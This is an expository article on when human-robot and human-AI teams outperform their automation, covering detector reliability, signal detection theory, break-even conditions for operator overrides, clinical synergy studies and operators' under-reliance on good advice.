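# When human-robot teams outperform their robot: team performance with imperfect automation

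## Human-robot teams and automation that makes mistakes

A human-robot team is one or more people and one or more robots that work on the same task and succeed or fail together. In a typical search and rescue case, three robots steer themselves through a collapsed building to search it while one person, the operator, follows them on a screen outside. A detector, which is software that searches camera images for people, flags every image that seems to show a survivor. It makes both possible kinds of mistake, missing some survivors and flagging some images that show only rubble.

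With no operator at all, the robots would still produce a result, namely a list of places to dig, with some survivors absent from it and some entries that lead nowhere. An operator can strike out a flag that plainly shows a slab of concrete, or send a robot back to a dark corner, or notice a hand that the software passed over. An operator can also strike out a real survivor, or call a robot away from the right place. So it is a real question whether the pair can do better than the robots would alone, and under what conditions. (Whether the pair does better than the operator would alone is a different test, and a team can pass one and fail the other.)

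Detectors of this kind still fail badly outside the laboratory. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, report that Manzini and Murphy ran one on 18,759 video frames from the search for a missing person, Patricia Wu-Murad. On a standard set of mountain-rescue photographs, the same detector had found 84% of the people, and 79% of its detections were correct. In the footage from the real search, it missed members of the search team, labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and produced no useful lead.

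### Reliability, misses and false alarms

The reliability of a detector, or of any other automation, is the share of cases in which it is correct. A miss is a failure to report a target that is there. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not. Reliability lumps the two errors together, which hides a good deal. Suppose two detectors each examine 200 images, of which 100 show a survivor and 100 show only rubble:

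| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Survivors missed | 30 | 10 |
| Rubble flagged (false alarms) | 10 | 30 |
| Rubble correctly passed over | 90 | 70 |
| Reliability | 80% | 80% |

Both detectors classify 160 of 200 images correctly. Detector A misses 30 people. Detector B misses only 10, but it leads rescuers to dig in 30 places where there is nobody.

A and B could easily be the same software with different thresholds. A detector scores each image for how strongly it resembles a person, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more survivors but also flags more rubble. Venkat and Anjali tested a widely used detector on aerial photographs of mountain country. At one setting it found 45.1% of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per photograph. A laxer setting found 53.1% but nearly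 doubled the false alarms, to 1.68 per photograph. Venkat and Anjali had chosen these settings at one location to give 0.5 and 1.0 false alarms per photograph, but at new locations the detector raised about 1.7 times as many as intended.

A single accuracy score can hide large differences in false alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, tested four off-the-shelf detectors on images from the forest floor. All four had similar average precision, a standard score that pools results over all thresholds, at 54 to 58 out of 100 for finding people. Kim and colleagues then ran them on 4,400 images that contained no person, using the same numerical threshold for all four. One raised about 21 false alarms per image, two raised at least one false alarm in 43% and 27% of the images respectively, and the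 fourth raised none. Part of that spread may come from the scoring scales, since a threshold that is lax for one detector can be strict for another, but an operator who used the software without adjusting it would still face the difference.

Reliability also depends on how common the targets are, a weakness that matters more in the field than in the laboratory because most images from a real search contain nobody. If 10 of 1,000 images show a survivor and the two detectors in the table err at the same rates as before, detector A finds 7 survivors and raises 99 false alarms, while detector B finds 9 and raises 297. Their reliabilities, which were equal before, are now about 90% and 70%. A detector that never flagged anything would find no survivors but still have a reliability of 99%, higher than either.

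### Sensitivity

Moving the threshold changes which errors a detector makes, but not how well it can tell people from rubble. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in 1954, provides a separate measure of that ability. In the standard version, which Landy sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*, each image yields one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. Images with a person yield higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary, and the two groups overlap. The theory assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector can only guess. As d′ increases, the curves overlap less.

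An experimenter can work out d′ from two observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the detector flags, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. This gives 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, for Detector A and 1.28 − (−0.52), the same value, for Detector B. The two detectors differ only in their thresholds.

The same measure works for people, and it converts easily into percentage correct if the judge is unbiased, meaning that the threshold lies exactly halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d′/2 away from the threshold, so the judge gets the same share of targets and of non-targets right. With targets and non-targets equally common,

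accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct, a d′ of 2 to 84%, and a d′ of 3 to 93%. Detectors A and B would each reach about 82% with the halfway threshold, slightly more than the 80% they manage with their lopsided ones.

With a bias present, percentage correct understates what a judge can do, sometimes by a lot. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives an invented example with 100 X-ray plates that show a tumour and 100 that do not. The doctors are right on 80% of each kind. A machine is right on 98% of the plates with tumours and 62% of those without. Both average 80%, yet the doctors have a d′ of 1.68 and the machine one of 2.36. With a halfway threshold the machine would be right about 88% of the time. (As Georgeson says, the assumption of equal spread may not hold, so figures like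 these are approximations.)

The halfway threshold is rarely the one to want, however. Landy derives the best one from two quantities, the odds against a target and the relative cost of the two errors. The detector should flag an image when the evidence favours a person by a factor of more than

(odds against a person) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the search with 10 survivors in 1,000 images, the odds against an image showing a survivor are 99 to 1, which calls for a strict threshold. But if missing a survivor is 99 times as bad as a wasted inspection, this offsets the odds and the halfway threshold is best. If a miss is even worse than that, the threshold should be laxer than halfway. According to Landy, when experimenters change how common targets are or the consequences of errors, people typically shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

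The distinction between threshold and sensitivity matters for a team because a second judge can add sensitivity. In Venkat and Anjali's system, the second judge was also a machine. The drone's detector picked out the 16 most promising patches of each photograph, and a larger model on the ground scored them again. The share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, about the same gain as with the laxer threshold, while false alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per photograph. That fall varied too much between locations to count as established, but false alarms certainly did not double. An operator who looks again at what the robot has flagged has the same role as the larger model.

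### What the operator does

Rechecking images the robot has flagged is one of several jobs an operator can do. With the least automation, the operator drives the robot remotely, using a joystick and camera. With more automation, the operator sets goals, such as a series of points to visit, and the robot finds its own way between them. With still more, the operator supervises and acts only when something goes wrong. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators bring foresight, knowledge of the context and a sense of what matters most, and they typically step in to free a stuck robot or redirect an inefficient one. Checking the robot's reports can be combined with any of these jobs or be the operator's only job.

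Each job takes a different amount of attention, which is usually scarce. *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* (Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, 2008) summarises a US Army research programme that measured this in simulations. Participants acted as gunners who had to spot threats around their own vehicle. Some also had to watch a robot, send it from point to point, or drive it remotely. The number of nearby threats they spotted fell almost linearly as the robot task became more demanding. When their attention was divided, people found more of the robot's targets by driving it than by letting it drive itself. But they missed more threats near their own vehicle, so whether the human helped depends on which targets are counted.

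Checking reports takes less effort, but an operator who looks only at flagged images can remove false alarms without recovering any misses. With the 200 images in the table, perfect checking of Detector A's 80 flags would remove its 10 false alarms and raise the result from 80% to 85%. Perfect checking of Detector B's 120 flags would raise it to 95%. If a human is going to check the flags anyway, there is a case for the laxer threshold, provided the operator has time for the extra flags and does not start to dismiss them.

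To recover misses, someone has to look at the images that the detector passed over, and nothing marks which of those images contain a miss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, make this point about drone searches in which one operator reviews the detector's output. They darkened photographs from two search-and-rescue collections to roughly the level of dim dusk, and all three detectors they tried found nobody. In 300 real night images from drones, 2 of 759 people were detected. An operator can see that a box around a bush is an error, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether it is empty or contains people the detector missed in the dark.

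Operators also differ in how they respond to the two kinds of error. In another experiment from the Army programme, an automated aid pointed gunners to possible targets. One version was prone to misses and the other to false alarms, and both were 60% reliable. Neither version was better overall. Participants who were confident in their ability to focus did better with the miss-prone aid, apparently because they kept looking for themselves. Less confident participants did better with the aid that was prone to false alarms, because they followed its cues. Barnes and colleagues attributed the difference to trust. In their view, the confident participants were too ready to ignore the aid when it was right (under-reliance), and the less confident ones were too ready to rely on it when it was wrong (over-reliance).

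### Four stages at which automation can help

So far the automation has mostly been a detector, but a robot automates other parts of the job too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a division into four functions that much later work has used. In the collapsed building they look like this:

1. Information acquisition: the robots move their cameras and microphones around and collect images and sound.
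2. Information analysis: the detector works out which images probably show a person.
3. Decision and action selection: a planning program proposes which robot should investigate which flag, or picks one.
4. Action implementation: the robot drives there.

The four-stage model lets designers automate each stage fully, partly or not at all, independently of the others. The American missile-defence system THAAD, for example, has high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, so that a human controls the launch. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank had drawn up a single scale of ten levels for decision-making. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) describes the scale as running from no automation at level 1 to full automation at level 10.

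The stage at which automation makes a mistake seems to affect how much harm the mistake does. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) cite a 1990 air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury, in which an imperfect aid gave people either information about a target or a recommendation about what it was. Imperfect recommendations harmed performance more than imperfect information, since people given only information still had to decide for themselves. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can safely automate the first two stages, gathering and analysing information, to a high level, but should automate decisions only moderately unless the automation is perfectly reliable, which it seldom is.

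Some researchers doubt that the model predicts much. In an exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems of real operating environments. Their objection applies to the design advice, but the four stages remain useful for describing which part of the work a robot has taken over.

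### Where the research comes from

Much of the early work concerned aviation, where pilots had to supervise good but imperfect automation. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry were writing about the problems of this automation by 1980. Warning alarms raised the same difficulty in a simpler form: a detector goes off when a threshold is crossed, and a person must decide whether to heed it. By the mid-1980s, researchers had also proposed adaptive aiding, in which help switches on or off according to the operator's load. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the origins of adaptive aiding in a history of the field.

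Military researchers then studied these questions with uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles. The Army programme that Barnes and colleagues describe ran for five years and produced nearly 100 papers, many on simulated missions in which one person had to handle several tasks at once. Meanwhile, roboticists were taking robots into rubble, farmland and tunnels, where they could study what an operator contributes on real terrain. In 2022 Robinson and colleagues compared search robots with and without an operator, and found that some of the operator's interventions helped and others did not.

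The newest research studies people working with any kind of AI, whether or not it has a robot body. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments and other empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025. Games, aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare each accounted for a substantial share of the studies. Since 2020, the emphasis has shifted from controlled demonstrations towards applied work where mistakes have serious consequences. The studies examined performance most often, ahead of trust.

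## What a team must do to beat its robot

### Three baselines

A human-robot team can outperform the human alone (which researchers call augmentation), the robot alone, or both (synergy, or complementarity). Outperforming the robot alone has no settled name, but it determines whether the operator is worth having.

Suppose an operator working alone classifies 70% of images correctly, the detector alone 85%, and the two together 80%. The detector raises the operator's accuracy by 10 percentage points, which is augmentation. But a rescue service that already owns the detector would get better results by using it alone. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies have shown augmentation mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Those people could have improved by always following its advice, which leaves only ethical and legal reasons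 for involving them.

If the operator instead scores 85% alone and the detector 70%, a team that still scores 80% beats its robot by 10 points. It does so only because the operator has partly replaced the detector, and the operator would score higher working alone. Beating the robot is a hard test only when the robot is the stronger partner.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A rescue service considering buying robots should compare the team with its people working alone. If it already has autonomous robots and is deciding whether to pay someone to supervise them, it should compare the team with the robots working alone. Performance justifies keeping both only if there is synergy, meaning that the team outperforms both the people alone and the robots alone.

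*SAPS* (2026) tested a method that blends an operator's remote control of a robot arm with the output of a pretrained control program. Fourteen operators used it in simulation and thirteen on a real arm. The blend succeeded at more tasks than the program alone in both settings, and on the real arm it also succeeded at more tasks than the same operators did by remote control alone. The result on the real arm is therefore synergy, which the study could not have shown without also running the program alone.

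### Rescues and spoiled cases

When the team and the robot are both right about a case, or both wrong, the case makes no difference to the comparison between them. That leaves two kinds. A rescue is a case that the robot gets wrong and the team gets right. A spoiled case is one that the robot gets right and the team gets wrong. So, counting each as a share of all cases,

team accuracy − robot accuracy = rescues − spoiled cases

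This holds for any team and any task with right and wrong answers. It becomes more informative with the robot's reliability written in. Let *a* be the reliability, *r* the share of the robot's errors that the team rescues, and *s* the share of the robot's correct outputs that the team spoils. The robot errs in a share 1 − *a* of cases, so the team wins only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *a* × *s*

or, rearranged, if *r* is more than *s* times *a*/(1 − *a*). That last fraction is the odds that the robot is right. The odds are about 2.3 to 1 at a reliability of 70%, 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%, and the demands on the operator grow with them. The table gives the share of the robot's errors that the team must rescue just to break even:

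| Robot's reliability | 1% of correct outputs spoiled | 5% spoiled | 20% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 12% | 47% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% | impossible |
| 99% | 99% | impossible | impossible |

An operator who wrongly overrules one correct output in twenty needs to catch only about one error in eight to beat a robot that is right 70% of the time. If the robot is right 90% of the time, the same operator must catch nearly half of its errors, and once reliability passes about 95%, even catching every error would not be enough. At 99%, an operator who catches every error can wrongly overrule no more than about 1% of the correct outputs if the team is to beat the robot.

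The operator's job also limits *r*. With Detector A from the earlier example, an operator who checks only the flags can correct the 10 false alarms but none of the 30 misses, so *r* cannot exceed 25%. If the operator corrects all 10 false alarms but also rejects 10 of the 70 survivors the detector correctly flagged, the team is no more accurate than the detector alone and misses 10 more survivors.

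The two rates tend to move together because an operator who intervenes more readily will rescue more of the robot's errors but also spoil more of its correct outputs. A good operator is one who can tell the errors from the correct outputs.

### Which disagreements the human should win

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this into formal conditions and check them against seven clinical studies. In these studies, the robot is a diagnostic program and the operator is a clinician. Clinicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then made a final decision, so the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team can be measured on the same cases.

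Their main result rests on three conditions, for decisions with two possible answers:

- Human correction: when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the AI is more often wrong than right.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the human is more often wrong than right.
- Agreement: when the human and the AI give the same answer at the outset, the final decision keeps it.

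By Theorem 1, a team that satisfies agreement achieves synergy exactly when it satisfies both kinds of correction. Under agreement, the team can correct an AI error only by siding with a human who is right, and can add an error only by siding with a human who is wrong when the AI is right. Human correction means that the team corrects more AI errors than it adds, which is equivalent to outperforming the AI. Algorithmic correction is the same comparison with the human as the baseline.

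Real clinicians sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI shared. Theorem 4 allows for this with two inequalities that together are equivalent to synergy. The first is

(wrong AI overruled − right AI overruled) > (shared right answers abandoned − shared wrong answers corrected)

The second inequality has the same right-hand side. Its left-hand side is the cases where the clinician rightly deferred to the AI minus those where the clinician wrongly deferred. Rearranging the first inequality gives rescues > spoiled cases again. The theorems are exactly true because they only rearrange counts of cases. They show which disagreements to count, but they cannot explain why a given team resolves its disagreements well or badly.

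In one of the studies, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays, and the counts show why Theorem 4 is needed. Over 288 decisions, they abandoned 16 right answers they shared with the AI and corrected only 10 shared wrong ones, a net loss of 6. But they overruled the AI rightly 45 times and wrongly 9 times, a margin of 36, and deferred to it rightly 38 times and wrongly 5 times, a margin of 33. Both margins are well above 6, and the team reached 88% accuracy, against 79% for the orthopaedists alone and 78% for the AI.

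Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. The published counts for one failure and one success give:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Human alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Team | 77% | 80% |
| AI errors rescued | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Correct AI outputs spoiled | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5.5%) |

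The radiologists who read the knee scans rescued a larger share of their AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but still scored three points below the AI. They spoiled one in five of its correct outputs, and because the AI was right 80% of the time, they would have had to rescue 81% of its errors to break even. The endoscopists needed to rescue only 15%. They beat their AI by seven points, but they were already about four points better than the AI before they saw its advice, so working with it added only about three points to what they could do alone.

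In all four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". In their account, a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so they stop catching the unusual cases it gets wrong.

Their own counts are more consistent with under-reliance on the AI. In the four failed studies, clinicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, so the AI's greater accuracy had not made them unwilling to contradict it. But when they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time. This under-reliance does the most harm when the AI is the better judge. The endoscopists followed the AI more readily, whether it was right or wrong. They kept a right answer against a wrong AI only 64% of the time,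 but adopted a right answer from it 77% of the time.

The four failures also all used a simulated AI, whereas two of the three successes used a real one. Campagner and colleagues did not design the comparison as a controlled experiment, and seven studies are too few to separate these explanations. But the counts do show that a team can perform worse than its AI even while catching most of the AI's errors.

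### How much an operator can add in principle

The accounting shows how well a team must perform to beat its robot, but not whether that is possible. Signal detection theory gives an upper limit on team performance, assuming that the robot shares all its evidence and that the human and robot make errors independently.

Suppose the robot's evidence about each image is a number, and so is the operator's, each with a standard deviation of 1. Call the robot's d′ *d*ᵣ and the operator's *d*ₕ. The team multiplies each number by a weight, *w*ᵣ or *w*ₕ, adds the results, and decides on the sum. The averages of the sum for images with and without a person lie *w*ᵣ*d*ᵣ + *w*ₕ*d*ₕ apart. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √(*w*ᵣ² + *w*ₕ²), and

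team d′ = (*w*ᵣ*d*ᵣ + *w*ₕ*d*ₕ) ÷ √(*w*ᵣ² + *w*ₕ²)

This is largest when each partner's weight is proportional to that partner's d′, a rule that Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call optimal weighting. Putting those weights in gives

best team d′ = √(*d*ᵣ² + *d*ₕ²)

The formula combines the two d′ values as Pythagoras's theorem combines the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so an operator whose d′ is much lower than the robot's adds little. A robot with a d′ of 3 is right about 93% of the time at the halfway threshold. An operator with a d′ of 1, who would be right 69% of the time alone, can raise the team's d′ to at most √10, or 3.16, and its accuracy to about 94%, which removes about one in seven of the robot's errors. An operator with a d′ of 2 (84% alone) can raise the team's d′ to at most 3.61 and its accuracy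 to about 96%, which removes nearly half of the errors. Two partners who each have a d′ of 1 can go from 69% alone to at most 76% together.

Those gains depend on how the team weights the two opinions. A natural approach is to weight them equally, which gives the team a d′ of (*d*ᵣ + *d*ₕ)/√2. For the robot with a d′ of 3 and the operator with a d′ of 1, this is 2.83, or 92% correct, so the team does worse than its robot even though both partners contributed useful evidence. Equal weighting beats the stronger partner only if the weaker one has at least 41% of its d′.

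A less accurate partner can still help a team. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models to tell the real abstract of a published study from a copy altered to report different results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. A statistical program then combined the answers, weighting each by how confident its source was. Adding a human improved every team of models, and pairing a model with a human worked better than pairing it with another model. Yáñez and colleagues had deliberately picked test cases and models for which the gap in accuracy was small because, they say, a teammate that is never wrong does not need help.

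### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, once we know whether an image shows a person, the robot's evidence does not help predict the operator's. But a survivor covered in grey dust looks like rubble to both a detector and someone watching the same video. As early as 1985, Sorkin and Woods, in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the human and the automation as two detectors on partly correlated noisy channels.

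Correlation usually lowers the ceiling. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive a version of the formula that allows for it. In the notation used above, with ρ for the correlation between the two partners' evidence,

best team d′ = √[(*d*ᵣ² + *d*ₕ² − 2ρ*d*ᵣ*d*ₕ) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

With ρ at zero, this is the earlier ceiling. As ρ rises, the ceiling drops until ρ equals the weaker partner's d′ divided by the stronger's, and at that point the weaker partner adds nothing. For a robot with a d′ of 3 and an operator with a d′ of 1, that happens at a correlation of only one third. (Beyond this point the formula climbs again, but only because an ideal team would then give the operator's evidence a negative weight, in order to cancel the noise that the two share. It is hard to picture anyone doing this in a real control room.)

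Steyvers and colleagues measured this correlation by having 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 kinds of object. It was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. At a correlation of 0.4, an operator would need a d′ above 1.2, or about 73% accuracy when working alone, for the team to outperform a robot with a d′ of 3.

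The same ordering appears with newer AI. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, had people and four AI models judge 999 images. The models tended to be right and wrong about the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. These figures compare right and wrong answers, not the evidence behind them, so they are not on the same scale as those of Steyvers and colleagues. Still, both studies suggest that a person is a better check on a machine than a second machine of similar quality.

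Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a simple threshold for how much error correlation a team can tolerate. But their formula for team accuracy gives 75% for two people who answer by independently flipping coins, when the true figure is 50%.

### Yes-or-no advice

Many robots give the operator much less than their full evidence. The operator sees a box around part of an image, or no box, but not whether the detector's score was far above the threshold or just over it. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much this missing information reduces the team's performance.

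An operator makes the best use of a yes-or-no aid by keeping two thresholds, a lax one for images the aid has flagged and a strict one for the rest. The more reliable the aid, the further apart the thresholds should be. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the operator and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where images without a target average −0.5 and images with one average +0.5, an operator working alone should say yes to anything above −0.69. With the aid, the threshold should drop to −1.32 after an alert and rise to 0.31 when there is none.

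By searching for the best combination of thresholds for human and aid, Meyer and Kuchar found the highest d′ that such a team can reach. It is approximately

√(*d*ₕ² + *d*ᵣ² − 0.3*d*ₕ*d*ᵣ)

When an aid gives only yes-or-no advice, a human and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach a team d′ of about 1.3, compared with 1.41 if the aid shares graded evidence. If the aid's d′ is 2 and the human's is 1, the team can reach only 2.06 with yes-or-no advice, compared with 2.24 with graded evidence. The aid in this second team is 84% accurate alone, and adding the human can raise accuracy to 85% with yes-or-no advice or 87% with graded evidence.

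Here are the ceilings for the robot that is right 93% of the time, from the formulas of Meyer and Kuchar and of Steyvers and colleagues:

| What the team has to work with | Operator with d′ of 1 | Operator with d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded evidence, independent errors | 94% | 96% |
| Graded evidence, correlation of one third | 93% | 94% |
| Yes-or-no advice, independent errors | 93% | 95% |

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* works out the ideal operator's performance by finding the probability that a flagged image shows a person and the same probability for an unflagged image, setting a threshold for each, and combining the results. For example, survivors appear in 70 of the 80 images that Detector A flags and in 30 of the 120 it does not. Suppose the operator has a d′ of 1, looks at all 200 images, and errs independently of the detector. This operator should accept nearly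 every flag and report a survivor in an unflagged image only on strong evidence. On average, this corrects about 8 of the 30 missed survivors and about 1 of the 10 false alarms, but introduces between 5 and 6 new errors, nearly all of them false alarms. The team gets 163 or 164 images right, compared with 160 for the detector alone.

Even an operator who uses the advice perfectly turns some of the detector's correct answers into errors, and looking at 200 images raises accuracy only from 80% to about 82%. Moving Detector A's threshold to the halfway point would give the same improvement without an operator. A fair test therefore compares the team with the robot at its best setting. An operator with a d′ of 2 would bring the team to about 89%, which Detector A could not reach at any threshold.

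Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when the operator trusts the aid too much or too little. The team gains most when operator and aid are about equally sensitive, and a wrong degree of trust then does little harm. When one is much more sensitive than the other, the team can do only slightly better than the stronger partner, and only within a narrow range of trust. Outside that range it can do considerably worse. An operator who relies too little on a very sensitive aid lowers the team's performance towards that of a human alone, so adding a human to a good automated system can make it worse. Meyer and Kuchar think their ceilings are probably too high, since operator and aid often receive correlated information.

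In principle, a team limited by yes-or-no advice could do better if the operator saw the detector's score. The clearest evidence comes from studies in which a program combines the human and machine answers. When Steyvers and colleagues gave their program each classifier's answer without its confidence, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.1% on the least distorted photographs and from 74.8% to 70.1% on the most distorted. Withholding the humans' confidence lowered accuracy by only 0.5 and 1 point, respectively. In the neuroscience task, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of models alone when the program did not use confidence. But Yáñez and colleagues also reanalysed the most distorted photographs with their own method and found that human-machine teams did equally well without confidence, apparently because the classifiers' scores clustered at the high end and carried little information.

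Graded advice has had mixed results when people combine it with their own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley list earlier experiments in which it helped, including one with a four-level alarm and one with a search aid that ranked locations on five levels, and others in which it did not. In their own experiments, people did about equally well with graded and yes-or-no advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time, and fell well short of the best possible performance with both. Graded advice raises the performance a team could reach, but the team benefits only if someone uses the extra information.

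### When accuracy is the wrong measure

So far, a miss and a false alarm have each counted as one error. Suppose an operator checks Detector A's 80 flags and removes all 10 false alarms but also, by mistake, 5 of the 70 survivors. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%, so the team has beaten its robot on accuracy. If missing a survivor is as bad as 99 wasted digs, however, the operator has saved 10 digs but done harm equal to 495, and the team has done far worse than its robot. The identity still works if each rescue and each spoiled case is weighted by the harm of the error involved. A team with lower accuracy than its robot can also do better by this measure if it avoids a few serious errors while adding many minor ones.

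The team should decide how to weigh wasted digs against missed people before anyone sees the results, and set the robot's threshold using the same weights. The operator's incentives need to match too. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator's payoffs are the same as the whole system's, but an operator who is blamed for every wasted dig and never hears about the people left behind has reason to strike out too many flags.

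A team can also be more accurate than its robots but too slow to find as many survivors. Suppose robots alone can search a whole building while rescue is still possible, and find 70% of the survivors. With an operator checking everything, they find 85% of the survivors in the areas they search, but cover only three quarters of the building in the same time. If survivors are spread evenly, the team finds 64% of them. The sensible measure for a search is the number of survivors found by a deadline. In other work, such as inspecting a bridge, a few extra hours may not matter.

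In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticise the usual definition of synergy for treating a gain of a tenth of a point the same as a gain of ten points, and for ignoring the time, effort and training behind the gain. They also object that the definition is purely relative. A team that is right 60% of the time has synergy if its members are right 55% and 52% of the time alone, but nobody should trust that team with a rescue. They propose that researchers aim for "efficient complementarity", in which the gain justifies the time, effort and training it takes.

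The amount of human review needed can vary a good deal between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid that adds nothing to accuracy may still be worth having if it makes the operator's work easier.

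### When there is no robot alone

The comparison assumes that the robot would produce some result without a human. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on the distinction between a human *in* the loop, who is part of a process that yields no output without them, and a human *on* the loop, who stands outside a process that would run anyway and can stop or change it. Detector A produces its flags whether or not anybody checks them, so its operator is on the loop. An operator who must choose every point the robot drives to is in the loop, because the robot would not move without them.

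A robot with a simple substitute for the missing human, such as a fixed search pattern, is a more useful baseline than one that never moves, which is no achievement to beat. The choice of substitute can decide the result, so a study needs to report it. The study also needs to report any human help the robot gets. If an engineer picks the threshold for each building, or someone frees the robot whenever it gets stuck, the "robot alone" is already a small team, and the comparison measures only what a second person adds.

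A team can also have an operator in name only. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much the outcomes of a joint system depend on its human, with autonomous weapons as the example. The human's share was often low even when the design gave the human major functions. Someone who approves every proposal, with no independent information about the targets, is formally in the loop, but the team's results will be the same as the robot's because that person neither corrects its errors nor overrides its correct decisions.

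Rescues are harder to count when the robot moves. A detector's output on one image does not change the next image, so an experimenter can record what the output would have been without the operator and count rescues afterwards. But when an operator turns a robot away from a corridor, everything the robot sees afterwards changes, and nobody can observe what it would have found otherwise. Experimenters then have to run separate missions with and without the operator and compare the totals. In the robot-arm experiment, *SAPS* could compare each operator's blended control with the same operator's remote control, but it could not pair the fully autonomous runs with individual operators and had to compare overall success rates.

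## How well operators use fallible advice

The ceilings worked out so far are for an operator who uses the robot's advice perfectly. Real operators lose part of the possible gain when they overrule the automation when it is right (under-reliance, which many papers call "disuse") or follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance, or "misuse"). The same person can do both in a single shift.

Only under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, can make a team less accurate than its robot. A team that always follows the robot is exactly as accurate as the robot. When the team is instead compared with the human working alone, the risk is over-reliance, because following a bad aid can lower the human's accuracy and ignoring it leaves that accuracy unchanged.

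### Ignoring good advice

Bartlett and McCarley measured under-reliance in three experiments. Volunteers played geologists sorting samples of an invented mineral. Each sample was a square of random blue and orange dots, mixed roughly 52 to 48, and the volunteer decided which colour dominated. Everyone sorted 100 samples alone and 100 with an aid, which they knew to be right 93% of the time. The aid's answer appeared before the picture, and after each sample the screen showed whether the volunteer had been right.

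The aid raised the accuracy of the 108 people in the analysis from about 84% alone to about 90%, but anyone who had copied its answer every time would have scored 93%. In the third experiment, people won or lost five points on every sample and still did no better.

Bartlett and McCarley then calculated what each person would have scored under seven rules for combining two opinions. The last column gives each rule's d′ minus the d′ people achieved, so a positive figure means the rule would have done better.

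| Rule | How it works | Rule minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the two graded opinions, giving the more sensitive partner more weight | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Average the two graded opinions equally | +0.92 |
| Best use of yes-or-no advice | Shift one's own threshold by the right amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Either one is enough | Report a target if either partner reports one | +0.46 |
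| Better partner decides | Always follow the more sensitive partner, here usually the aid | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, follow the aid half the time, at random | −0.27 |

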